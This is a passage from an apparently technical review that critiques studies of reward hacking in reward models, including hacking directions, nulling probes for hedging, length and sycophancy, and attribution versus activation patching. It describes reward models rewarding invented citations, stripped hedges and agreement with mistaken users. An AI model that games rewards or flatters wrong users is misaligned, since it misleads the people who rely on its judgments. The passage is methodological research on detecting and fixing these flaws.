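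The exceptions may have very little in common. Suppose a flaw lowers the hacked answer's score by 1 point on average, and unrelated differences between the two answers add random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the score gaps follow a normal distribution, the hacked answer scores higher in about 16% of pairs, or roughly 3 in 19, and leads by an average of 0.53 points in those pairs. Looking only at these pairs selects for the unrelated differences that raised the hacked answer's score, so the reward model appears to reward the flaw even though it correctly penalises it.

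Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns against a blanket ban on reusing data. It quotes a narrower condition from the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who say that reuse invalidates a test if the test statistic depends on the selection rule even when there is no real effect. The fooled-pair cosine meets this condition because the selection rule requires w_r·d_i to be positive, and the test statistic is the average of w_r·d_i divided by two lengths.

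Filtering for pairs that fool the model can still make sense when repairing a reward model. If the model already scores the flawed response lower in most pairs, the unfiltered direction describes something that the head correctly penalises, and removing it would weaken that penalty. The fooled pairs at least point towards something that raised the score when it shouldn't have. The cosine doesn't show whether removing the direction helps on new pairs.

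### Is 0.24 large?

Selection fixes the sign of the cosine, so only its size could be informative. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction typically has a size of about 1/√d. For the older Skywork 8B model, d = 4,096, so the chance level is 0.016, and the model's average of 0.29 is 18 times that. For the 0.6B model, d is only 1,024, which raises the chance level to 0.031, but the average is still more than five times chance.

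But a random direction is the wrong comparison, because nobody selected it for scoring well. Suppose instead that the differences between hacked and gold hidden states are pure noise, equally strong in all d dimensions, and that we keep only those with a positive component along w_r. The kept components average about 0.8 standard deviations. The noise in the other d − 1 dimensions shrinks as we average over N pairs, but it doesn't vanish. The expected cosine is roughly

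0.8 / √(0.64 + (d − 1)/N)

With nine fooled pairs and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.04, already more than double the usual chance level. It rises towards 1 as the number of pairs, N, grows, so with unlimited pairs the procedure would return w_r.

A cosine of 0.04 is far below 0.24, but the calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every dimension. Hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If the noise were confined to 100 equally strong dimensions, one of them along w_r, the same formula would give 0.23. The number 100 is only an example, but it shows that selection could produce the whole reported average without any shared hacking feature. Ruling this out requires knowing how the differences are distributed.

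A few rough comparisons from the published numbers give no reason to think 0.24 is special. On the older Skywork 8B model, the four hacking directions have cosines of 0.20 to 0.38 with the head, while Nadaf found 0.25 to 0.34 for six ordinary concepts, including helpfulness and formality. The reward models' correct judgments are also at least as closely aligned with the head as their mistaken ones. In the six combinations where at most a quarter of the pairs were fooled, the all-pairs cosine averages −0.27 and the fooled-only cosine averages +0.19. The all-pairs average would be even more negative without the fooled pairs, which pull it toward zero.

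Models with large fooled-only cosines also tend to have large all-pairs cosines, ignoring the sign, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 across the eight models. We would expect this if the models differ in how much of *any* change between two answers lies along the head. The 1.8B InternLM2 model fits this explanation well, as its cosines are large both when it is fooled and when it isn't. Eight models provide only weak evidence, but this is another reason not to read 0.52 as a measure of how much that model rewards hacking.

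A proper control would apply the same selection to other kinds of errors. It would take pairs whose worse answer has an unrelated flaw, such as an arithmetic mistake, and keep those where the reward model chose the worse answer. It would then match the number of pairs and the size of the score gaps, and compute the cosine in the same way. If these errors also gave a cosine of about 0.24, that value would be typical of reward-model errors in general. If hacked answers gave a clearly higher cosine, they would share something that other errors lack.

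A check that needs less compute would keep the hidden states but replace w_r with a random vector, call a pair "fooled" whenever that vector scores the hacked answer higher, and repeat the calculation many times. This would show how large a cosine results from selecting pairs this way with those hidden states, although a random vector may behave differently from a head trained together with the transformer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this kind of test across the field. Its title refers to a study in which a brain scan of a dead fish, analysed with then-standard methods, appeared to show responses to human emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise find plausible structure in networks with random weights. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that look large compared with chance but not with a randomised network.

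### How many pairs a direction needs

Each of the 31 directions comes from between 3 and 20 pairs that fooled the reward model. Four come from only three pairs, so one unusual pair can change the direction substantially. Two of those four are for citation inflation, where GRM and FsfairX were each fooled on 3 of 19 training pairs.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when a direction is the difference between a fixed average and the average of N random samples, its total variance is proportional to 1/N. The same scaling applies to an average of N independent differences. The typical sampling error is therefore proportional to 1/√N, so a direction from three pairs has about seven times the error of one from 150.

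Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many contrast pairs are needed to estimate a direction, using 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, an ordinary language model. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs and then recomputed it from small random subsets. For most behaviours, the cosine with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions needed fewer pairs.

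If the hidden-state differences in RewardHackBench were as noisy as those of a behaviour that only just reached 0.95 at 150 pairs, a direction computed from nine pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the true direction, and one from three pairs about 0.3. These figures are extrapolated from Braun's results, which came from a different kind of model, a middle layer and short multiple-choice answers. Rewrites that all introduce the same flaw could have more consistent effects. Splitting the fooled pairs in half and comparing the directions from each half would test this, at least for subcategories with enough pairs.

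Noise also affects the cosine with w_r. Random variation perpendicular to the head makes m longer without changing the score gap, which lowers the cosine, while selection raises it. The balance depends on N, so it is hard to compare GRM's cosines of 0.16 on citation inflation (three pairs) and 0.27 on missing elements (ten pairs).

The GRM result on hedge stripping avoids most of these problems. GRM scored the hacked answer higher in all 20 training pairs, so the filter removed nothing, and the cosine is 0.33 with or without it. The positive sign is a real finding here, because it shows that when GPT-5-mini deleted words like "likely" from a legal answer, GRM's hidden state moved on average in a direction that its reward head scores higher. Length can't explain this, since 17 of the 20 pairs differed by at most five tokens. Liu and colleagues chose this subcategory because GRM did badly on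 it, but GRM also did badly on the new pairs in the test split.

The RM-Mistral results show why the new pairs matter. The model preferred the hacking response on 16 of the same 20 training pairs, and the cosine between its hacking direction and its reward head is positive (0.07) even without the filter. But it preferred the gold answer on 57% of the 70 test pairs, so a direction estimated from all of those pairs might well have a negative cosine with the head.

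## How many directions a bias occupies, and whether it can be separated from quality

If a reward model's preference for invented citations lay along one direction that represented nothing else, removing that direction would fix the flaw without reducing accuracy. If the same direction also helped the model tell good answers from bad ones, removing it would make the model less accurate. If the preference were spread over several directions, removing one would leave the others. Liu and colleagues and Fein and colleagues both ran experiments relevant to these possibilities, and they appear to disagree about sycophancy.

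### Splitting off the style component

To find out how much of a hacking direction is ordinary style, Liu and colleagues first estimate a style direction for each reward model. They take gold answers from the subcategories they aren't trying to repair, average the final hidden states of the longest quarter, subtract the average for the shortest quarter, and scale the result to length 1. They then split each hacking direction into two parts at right angles:

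v = (v·v_sty) v_sty + remainder

The cosine between the hacking and style directions averages 0.40 across the eight models and ranges from 0.17 in the 20B InternLM2 model to 0.65 in the 1.8B one. With a cosine of 0.40, style accounts for 16% of the hacking direction's squared length.

Although the style direction comes from comparing long answers with short ones, Liu and colleagues argue that it captures elaboration and polish more than length. They cite an average correlation of only 0.20 between how far a pair moves along the direction and how many tokens the hacked answer adds. But many of the pairs barely differ in length, which leaves little length variation to correlate with. On made-up sources, where the hacked answers are about 40 tokens longer, the correlation is 0.74 in the 0.6B Skywork model and 0.60 in GRM. On citation inflation, where they are also longer, it ranges from −0.13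 to 0.55 across models. So the direction probably tracks length in some models and not in others. It may also reflect subject matter, since the longest and shortest answers respond to different questions.

Liu and colleagues then removed the style direction alone, the remainder alone, and the whole hacking direction. The table gives the percentage-point change in gold-preference rate on the target subcategories.

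| Reward model | Style only | Remainder only | Whole direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | −4.0 | +6.0 | +27.9 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | −15.4 | +3.9 | +19.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | +8.6 | +2.8 | +27.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | +1.1 | +6.9 | +10.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | +3.5 | +5.1 | +13.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | −2.1 | +7.7 | +13.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B (older) | +1.4 | +1.8 | +12.2 |
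| InternLM2 20B | +0.4 | +8.3 | +8.7 |
| Mean | −0.8 | +5.3 | +16.7 |

The effects of the two partial edits add up to 4.5 points on average, far less than the 16.7 points from removing the whole direction. Liu and colleagues call this super-additive and conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact.

### Scores add up, but win rates don't

The reward head is linear and can't make features interact, so style's contribution to the score doesn't depend on anything else in the hidden state. If a hacked answer differs from the gold one exactly along v, removing v changes the score gap by the sum of the changes from the two partial edits.

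The gold-preference rate isn't additive in this way, because an edit changes it only when a pair's gap crosses zero. Suppose a head gives every hacked answer 0.4 points for style and 0.6 for the remainder, and the gold answer initially wins 62 of 100 pairs. The table shows the hacked answer's lead after each edit.

| Number of pairs | Original lead | Style removed | Remainder removed | Both removed |
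|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 12 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 21 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Gold wins | 62 | 62 | 67 | 79 |

The changes are 0, +5 and +17 points, close to the reported averages, although every score in the table is a plain sum.

This example is contrived because it has no near-ties, but a smoother one gives the same pattern. Suppose the gold answer's lead is the sum of three independent, normally distributed contributions. Style has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7, the remainder has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.35, and everything else has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The gold answer then wins 62.3% of the time. Removing style lowers this by 0.6 percentage points, removing the remainder raises it by 5.1, and removing both raises it by 16.5. Style and the remainder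 mostly add noise that hides the more reliable third contribution, and removing one still leaves the noise from the other.

The second example also assumes that removing v removes the contributions of both style and the remainder. This is true only if the head weights the two in the same proportion as v does. Style and the remainder span a plane, and v is only one direction in it, so removing v is a different edit from removing both parts. A proper test of additivity would remove the whole plane and report the change in score gaps instead of wins.

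Features could still interact inside the transformer, before the final hidden state exists. Edits to the last linear step can't show whether they do.

Liu and colleagues also describe reward hacking as a multidimensional subspace, but their method fixes the number of dimensions in advance. They take one direction for each of three or four target subcategories and discard a dimension only if it is numerically zero, which would almost never happen with noisy averages. Some of the directions overlap substantially. In the 1.8B InternLM2 model, the directions for missing elements and user-aligned reasoning have cosines of 0.79 and 0.84 with the style direction, so their cosine with each other must be at least 0.33.

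### Nulling directions from matched answers

Fein and colleagues build each direction, which they call a difference-of-means probe, by subtracting the average hidden state of answers without a feature from the average of answers with it, then scaling the result to length 1. The hedging probe comes from hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, and the length probe comes from padded and concise versions of correct math answers. The two versions of an answer are equally correct, so the probe should contain little information about correctness. Each question set provides at least 500 examples for building probes, whereas a typical hacking direction is built from about nine fooled pairs.

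Nulling subtracts the part of a hidden state that lies along the probe p:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

Fein and colleagues set the edit strength α to 1 in most experiments, which completely removes the part of the activation along the probe's direction. To null several probes, they first make them orthogonal so that they don't subtract any shared part twice. With a linear reward head, nulling gives the same scores as removing the direction from the head.

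The table shows each measure before and after nulling. The first two columns give the change in accuracy when the correct answer is verbose or hedged. The last two show how often the reward model scores a direct correct answer above the hedged version, averaged over four question sets. One of these covers questions the model gets right when neither answer is hedged, and the other covers questions it gets wrong.

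| Reward model | Verbose | Hedged | Prefers direct, model right | Prefers direct, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | −9.4 → +3.6 | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | −30.6 → +1.5 | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | −23.1 → −1.8 | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | −22.6 → −0.5 | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% |
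| Skywork-Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | −27.1 → −0.8 | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% |

Nulling nearly eliminates the hedging penalty in all five models. It removes most of the verbosity penalty in three of the four newer models, and their accuracy on concise answers changes by less than a point. DeBERTa also loses its preference for long answers, which lowers its accuracy on verbose answers from 83.7% to 46.6%.

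Nulling the hedging direction weakens Skywork-Llama's preference for direct answers that are correct. On questions the model gets right, it should prefer the direct version, but nulling reduces how often it does so from 98% to 65%. Before nulling, however, it preferred the direct version almost as often on questions it got wrong. Nulling widens the gap between the two rates from 4 points to 26, so the remaining preference depends much more on whether the model can identify the right answer. A large bonus for directness seems to have hidden a smaller, useful signal, which is good evidence that this bias can be separated from quality.

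Stated confidence is harder to separate from quality. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the correlation between a model preferring higher confidence and getting the question right. Nulling the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen 8B, but lowered it in the two Llama-based models, from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's and from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI's. Removing only half of the component (α = 0.5) raised the correlation to 0.33 in AllenAI's model and left it unchanged in Skywork-Llama. The directions in these two models evidently carried some information that the models should use.

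Nulling several probes together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that no intervention was worse than the original by their margin of 5 points, but that margin is lenient because it is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Among the newer models, the largest loss from nulling a single bias was 1.9 points, for AllenAI's model with the length probe nulled.

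Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores. In one Skywork model, nulling the hedging direction shrank the average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, although no Skywork model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points. Fein and colleagues interpret smaller gaps as a sign that nulling removed spurious inflation. Alternatively, the direction may have carried real information about quality that other directions also carry, so the ranking would survive without it.

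A probe made from padded math answers doesn't capture everything about length. Nulling the probe cut the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in DeBERTa, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in AllenAI's model. That model tended to score longer responses higher but penalised padding, and nulling removed part of the penalty. The hedging probe transferred as intended. In 257 cases where nulling it changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale).

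### Counting directions by repeated projection

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, a way to keep linear classifiers from detecting a feature. The method trains a classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction that classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps because the new classifier can often still detect the feature along another direction.

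Fein and colleagues use one round of this to test whether a bias occupies a single direction. They report the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the feature above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models.

| Feature | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
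| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreeing with a wrong user or a right one | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The clearest example is length in AllenAI's model, where the AUC drops from 0.996 to 0.509. In the 0.6B Skywork model, it drops only from 1.000 to 0.770. Fein and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to an encoding spread over several directions. They class length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, and those in the last two rows as high-complexity.

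Removing a single direction is always enough to hide a two-class label from linear classifiers, however complicated the concept behind it. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the two classes have the same average hidden state. Projecting out the direction between the two averages makes them equal, at least on the data used to compute them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender information about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection. A classifier's direction can differ from the direction between the averages, so an AUC of 0.770 after one round may mean only that the first classifier's direction was an inefficient one to remove.

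The results also don't separate the biases as neatly as the two labels do. In the 0.6B Skywork model, model style falls from 0.850 to 0.534 after one removal, and position falls similarly, from 0.889 to 0.511.

Making a feature harder for a classifier to detect doesn't necessarily stop it from affecting the score. Despite that large fall in AUC for position, nulling the position probes barely helped the 0.6B Skywork model on multiple-choice math, where the spread in its accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 17.2 points to 16.0. The spread stayed at about 7.6 points in Skywork-Llama. Only DeBERTa improved substantially, from 27.7 points to 4.3.

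### Model style

Fein and colleagues define model-style bias as a correlation between a response's score and how typical the response is of a particular language model. They measured typicality for ten language models and 4,800 responses by taking the text's per-byte probability under each model and subtracting the median for nine others.

The correlations are weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but all five reward models favour text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Two of the five are Llama-based, so a preference for text from their own model family can't be the whole explanation. Quality could be part of it, because a good reward model would show the same correlation if better answers happened to look more like Qwen2.5-7B's.

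Fein and colleagues argue that a global linear correction can't work here because style is tied to content and depends on the prompt. That is plausible, but the projection results don't establish it, since removing one direction hid most of the style signal in four of the five models. A more direct test would compare answers with the same content written in different models' styles.

### When a bias is correlated with quality

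Matching makes length and hedging easier to separate from quality. Without it, there is a limit on how cleanly an edit can remove a feature. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for any two-valued feature correlated with a two-valued label.

The proof is short. Suppose that 70% of the answers that agree with the user are good, compared with 40% of those that disagree. Let g and b be the average hidden states of good and bad answers after some edit. If the edit has removed agreement *within* each group, then agreeing and disagreeing answers have these averages:

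agreeing: 0.7g + 0.3b

disagreeing: 0.4g + 0.6b

The difference is 0.3(g − b). To remove agreement from the answers as a whole, the edit must make this zero, which requires g = b. But then no linear head can give good answers a higher average score than bad ones. An edit that removes agreement overall therefore either destroys the linear quality signal or leaves agreement detectable among answers of the same quality.

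He and colleagues tested the result on image models. In chest X-rays, for instance, a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After a standard erasure method had hidden the tube overall, it could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. The same mathematics applies to a reward model's hidden states. It also explains the advantage of Fein and colleagues' hedging pairs, in which correct answers are equally common with and without the hedge. The difference (0.3 in the example) is then zero from the start, so the conflict disappears.

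### Agreement with users

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues add a suggested answer to the user's question and compare replies that accept it with replies that give another answer. The probe is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups of replies. The suggested answer is right in some cases and wrong in others, so correctness cancels out of the probe only if those cases balance.

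They then measure caving, which is how often a wrong suggestion misleads the reward model on questions it gets right on its own, and the help rate, which is how often a correct suggestion leads it to the right answer on questions it gets wrong on its own. Averaged over the five models and four question sets, nulling reduces caving from 44% to 38% and the help rate from 51% to 27%. The help rate falls by more than four points for each point that caving falls.

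The worst result is for AllenAI's model on multiple-choice math, where nulling lowers the help rate from 96.3% to 27.6% and raises caving from 75.6% to 88.7%. If the direction had carried only a general bonus for agreeing, both rates should have fallen. The rise in caving suggests that it also carried information about which answer was correct.

Both rates fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, as expected if the probe mostly captures agreement in general. A single direction may therefore represent agreement well enough. Removing it is still a poor fix, because the flaw is agreeing *when the user is wrong*, and a linear edit can target that only if the hidden state represents agreement with a mistaken user differently from agreement with a correct one.

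The last row of the AUC table tests whether a classifier can separate wrong agreement from right agreement, while the other rows test only whether a feature is detectable. The near-chance results in most models suggest that it can't do so reliably. However, the classifier has to use one direction for every question, whereas a reward model only has to compare answers to the same question. Skywork-Qwen 8B has the highest AUC, 0.771, and was also good at distinguishing wrong users from right ones in practice.

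Experiments show that ordinary language models can represent agreement with true claims separately from agreement with false ones. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, estimated a direction for each, using questions to which the model knew the answer. In a 30B Qwen model, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). They became moderately aligned again from layer 30. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest change in the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

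*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) got a less selective result by averaging all agreement together. It took the difference between agreeing and disagreeing states in layer 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used it to steer the model towards disagreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, such as cats versus dogs. It also fell by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test using only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model rarely agreed with those even before steering.

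Vennemeyer and colleagues separated true from false agreement before averaging, but Buchan did not, and neither did Fein and colleagues. EleutherAI, an AI research group, proved that any linear classifier that predicts a label better than a constant guess must have a positive dot product with the difference of averages for that label. A direction built from the broad label "agrees" will therefore overlap with every linear signal that predicts agreement, including the useful ones.

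Where researchers intervene could also matter. Nulling acts on the final hidden state, but in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, the two kinds of agreement had partly realigned in the late layers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that a subset of attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, was easier to steer than other components. A reward model might distinguish the two kinds of agreement in those heads and lose part of that distinction by the last layer, but this is a guess because these experiments used models that generate text.

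Linear methods looked more promising in an earlier study. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model and lowered the reward when they appeared. Optimising for the adjusted reward made several open language models less sycophantic. This shows that a linear signal can reduce sycophancy, but it is harder to do so without also making models agree less with users who are right.

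### The gains on RewardHackBench's sycophantic pairs

Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding that sycophancy resists linear edits. After they removed the hacking directions, the average gold-preference rate on their sycophantic category rose from 76.8% to 90.2%, and the rate rose in all eight reward models.

Only 70 of this category's 210 test pairs, those for user-aligned reasoning, are about agreeing with users. The rest are split evenly between safety disclaimers and hedge stripping. Hedge stripping was a target in all eight models, but user-aligned reasoning was a target in only two, the 1.8B InternLM2 model and RM-Mistral. GRM's wins in the category rose from 136 to 188. It had originally lost only 19 pairs outside hedge stripping, so at least 33 of the 52 additional wins came from hedge stripping. Fein and colleagues also found that linear edits work well on hedging.

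In the pairs that do concern agreement, those for user-aligned reasoning, the hacked answer is always the one that favours what the user wants, so a reward model that penalised all agreement would do very well on them. Fein and colleagues found the main drawback of nulling in cases where the user was right, and RewardHackBench has no such cases. Adding pairs in which the law supports the user's preferred outcome, and the gold answer accepts it, would show whether the edited models had become better at resisting users who are wrong or just less willing to agree.

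## Whether alignment with the reward head shows what causes a preference

A positive cosine between a feature's direction and the reward head is often the first step in a longer argument about what to repair:

1. The direction of some feature, such as a confident tone, has a positive cosine with w_r.
2. So the feature raises the score of responses that have more of it.
3. So the component that wrote the feature into the hidden state caused the preference.
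4. So removing that component would fix the preference.

The step from 1 to 2 is simple algebra if the direction comes from the final hidden state. The later steps depend on earlier layers of the network, where that algebra no longer holds. The reward-lens library has tools for examining both, and Nadaf tried them on the older Skywork 8B model and on ArmoRM.

### From a direction to the score

Adding α units of a direction v to the final hidden state changes the score by

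w_r·(h + αv) − w_r·h = α(w_r·v) = α‖w_r‖ cos(w_r, v)

This is true of any v, including a random one. It doesn't show that hacked responses contain more of the feature, which takes a separate measurement.

Nadaf estimated directions for six concepts from contrasting examples, then added each direction to the residual stream at strengths from −2 to 2. The slope is the change in score per unit added. The last column is the slope divided by the cosine, calculated from Nadaf's figures for Skywork.

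| Concept | Cosine with w_r | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Nadaf calls the slopes causal and takes the straight lines as a strong signal that the concepts are linear directions. But the library extracts and adds the vectors at the final layer by default, where the formula guarantees a nearly straight line for any vector and a nearly constant ratio between slope and cosine, as the last column shows. The slopes are therefore just the cosines multiplied by about 2.9. A random direction, with a typical cosine of 0.016, would give an equally straight line with a slope of about 0.05.

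Adding the vectors at an earlier layer, such as layer 15, would be a real test, because the remaining layers could amplify, eliminate or reverse the concept's effect.

Confidence and hedging are supposed to be opposites, but their cosines with the reward head are both positive and nearly equal. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part and a concept-specific part, and that the specific parts are exact opposites. The shared part then contributes 0.253 to both cosines. The specific part adds 0.008 for confidence and subtracts 0.008 for hedging, which is half the size expected from a random direction.

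The shared part could come from how the contrast pairs were written, for example if the positive examples were more elaborate or polished. The other four concepts also have positive cosines, which is consistent with this explanation. Alternatively, the cosines for confidence and hedging might both reflect the concepts themselves, if each was contrasted with a neutral answer that expressed neither. Subtracting the average of the six vectors from each one and recomputing the cosines would show how much is specific to each concept.

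Alignment with the head can also change while the reward model's preferences stay the same. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* fine-tuned reward models on harmful data and, as a control, on harmless data about medical politeness. The spread of every version's scores on RewardBench 2 shrank by a factor of three to six, while overall accuracy fell by less than 5.5 points. The average hidden states moved towards a right angle with the original head, but only the harmful data reversed preferences.

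### The built-in hacking scores

Reward-lens also includes a detector that compares matched answers with and without a bias. It reports Cohen's d, the mean score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive d means the reward model scores the biased answers higher on average.

| Bias | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
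| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |
| Repetition | infinite | infinite | 1 |

With two pairs, d depends heavily on how similar the two differences are. Differences of −1.0 and −1.2 have the same mean as −0.2 and −2.0, but d is nine times as large for the first two. With only one pair there is no spread, so d is infinite. On confidence, neither model's result is close to significant in a t-test (p is roughly 0.2 to 0.3), so their opposite signs are weak evidence that the models differ.

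If the differences are normally distributed, a d of −2.08 would mean that Skywork penalises confidence in about 98% of pairs. In the much larger hedge-stripping test by Liu and colleagues, Skywork scored the hedged answer higher in 44 of 70 pairs, or 63%. The two tests may involve different kinds of confidence, but the gap is still a reason to distrust the size of the effect.

These scores also seem to conflict with the concept results. Skywork's confidence direction raises the reward score, but in the detector's results Skywork penalises confident answers. Nadaf notes a similar conflict between agreement (a cosine of +0.34) and sycophancy (a d of −5.82), and suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This may be right, but a few unrepresentative pairs would explain both conflicts equally well. Nadaf describes the default pairs as diagnostic and recommends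 at least 30 per bias.

### When a preference lines up with the head

To follow a preference through the network, reward-lens projects each response's last-token residual stream onto w_r after every layer and takes the difference between the two responses. Nadaf counts a preference as formed at the first layer where this difference has the same sign as its final value and is at least half as large.

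On Skywork, this happens at an average depth of 0.90 for helpfulness and safety, 0.91 for correctness and 0.93 for verbosity, or around layer 29 of 32. These averages come from 200 pairs per dimension (95 for verbosity), so they are much better supported than the hacking scores.

The projections onto w_r don't show that Skywork works out which answer is better only at layer 29. The head reads the residual stream after the last layer, so earlier layers need not represent this information along w_r. Layer 15 could contain a clear signal that a citation is fake, in a direction orthogonal to w_r, and a later layer could convert that signal into a lower score. The signal's projection onto w_r would be zero at layer 15, even though the model had already detected the fake citation.

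Researchers met the same problem when they projected the layers of ordinary language models onto the vocabulary. The tuned lens, a later version of that method, trains a separate translation for each layer. A simple equivalent for a reward model would be to train a classifier at each layer to predict which response wins. If the classifier succeeded at layer 15, the later depth at which alignment with the reward head appears would show where the preference takes the format the head uses, not where it originates.

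### Splitting the score among components

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so applying w_r to each output gives that component's contribution to the score, a method called attribution. On Skywork, the last MLP (layer 31, counting from 0) is among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. The MLPs just before it are nearly as consistent.

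The split is exact before the final rescaling, which reward-lens leaves out of these projections. Rescaling divides the whole vector by its size, so one component's effect on the actual score depends on all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model. Attribution with an assumed fixed rescaling factor had an average error equal to 49% of the average true direct effect of an attention head. Fine-tuning the model to work without this kind of rescaling reduced the error to zero.

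A direct effect is only what a component adds to the final sum. It leaves out everything that later components do in response. Suppose an invented citation earns a hacked answer 1 point, through three components:

- E, an early component, detects the citation and records it in an entry of the hidden state that the head ignores.
- M reads that entry and adds 1 unit of authoritative tone, which the head scores at 1 point.
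- N comes after M and adds 0.7 units of tone if there is a citation but M has added nothing.

Researchers measure a component's total effect with activation patching. They run the model on one response but replace the component's output with its output on a second response, in this case a gold answer with no citation.

| Component | Attribution | Fall in score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1.0 |
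| M | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| N | 0 | 0 |

Attribution ranks M first and swapping ranks E first, and neither is mistaken. The backup, N, is also plausible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost effect.

Swapping a component's output from the worse response into the better one tests whether the component is necessary for the preference. Swapping in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore the preference. If either of two components is enough to produce a preference, the first test can miss both, while the second finds them.

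So the step from 2 to 3 can fail even when every measurement is perfect. The last MLP may contribute the most to the score only because earlier components pass their results through it. This would also explain why mostly the same components rank highest for helpfulness, safety and correctness on Skywork. Attribution would point to the last MLP whether the model rewarded an invented citation or an arithmetic mistake.

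### The attribution and swapping experiment

Nadaf compared the two measures across all 64 attention and MLP blocks, using the necessity test. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a block's attribution and the size of its swapping effect.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

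Nadaf mainly concludes that attribution doesn't predict causal importance. However, each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, the first in its category. The p-value of 0.0002 for Skywork on helpfulness comes from treating the 64 blocks as the sample, so it doesn't show whether a second pair would behave similarly. Computing time probably explains the small sample, since one pair takes about half an hour on an A100 GPU, and 200 pairs would take about 100 hours.

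A larger problem is that, on the Skywork helpfulness pair, the components with the largest attributions had almost no effect when swapped. These were the last three MLPs, with attributions of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest swapping effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention block (6.09 points).

Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate for a missing late MLP, as N does for M. That could be true of the MLP in layer 30, but not of the one in layer 31, because only the final rescaling comes after it. Replacing the layer 31 MLP's output at the last token with its output at the other response's last token should change the score by about its attribution of 5.60 points, apart from the effect of rescaling. An effect near zero must therefore have a cause other than compensation by parallel paths.

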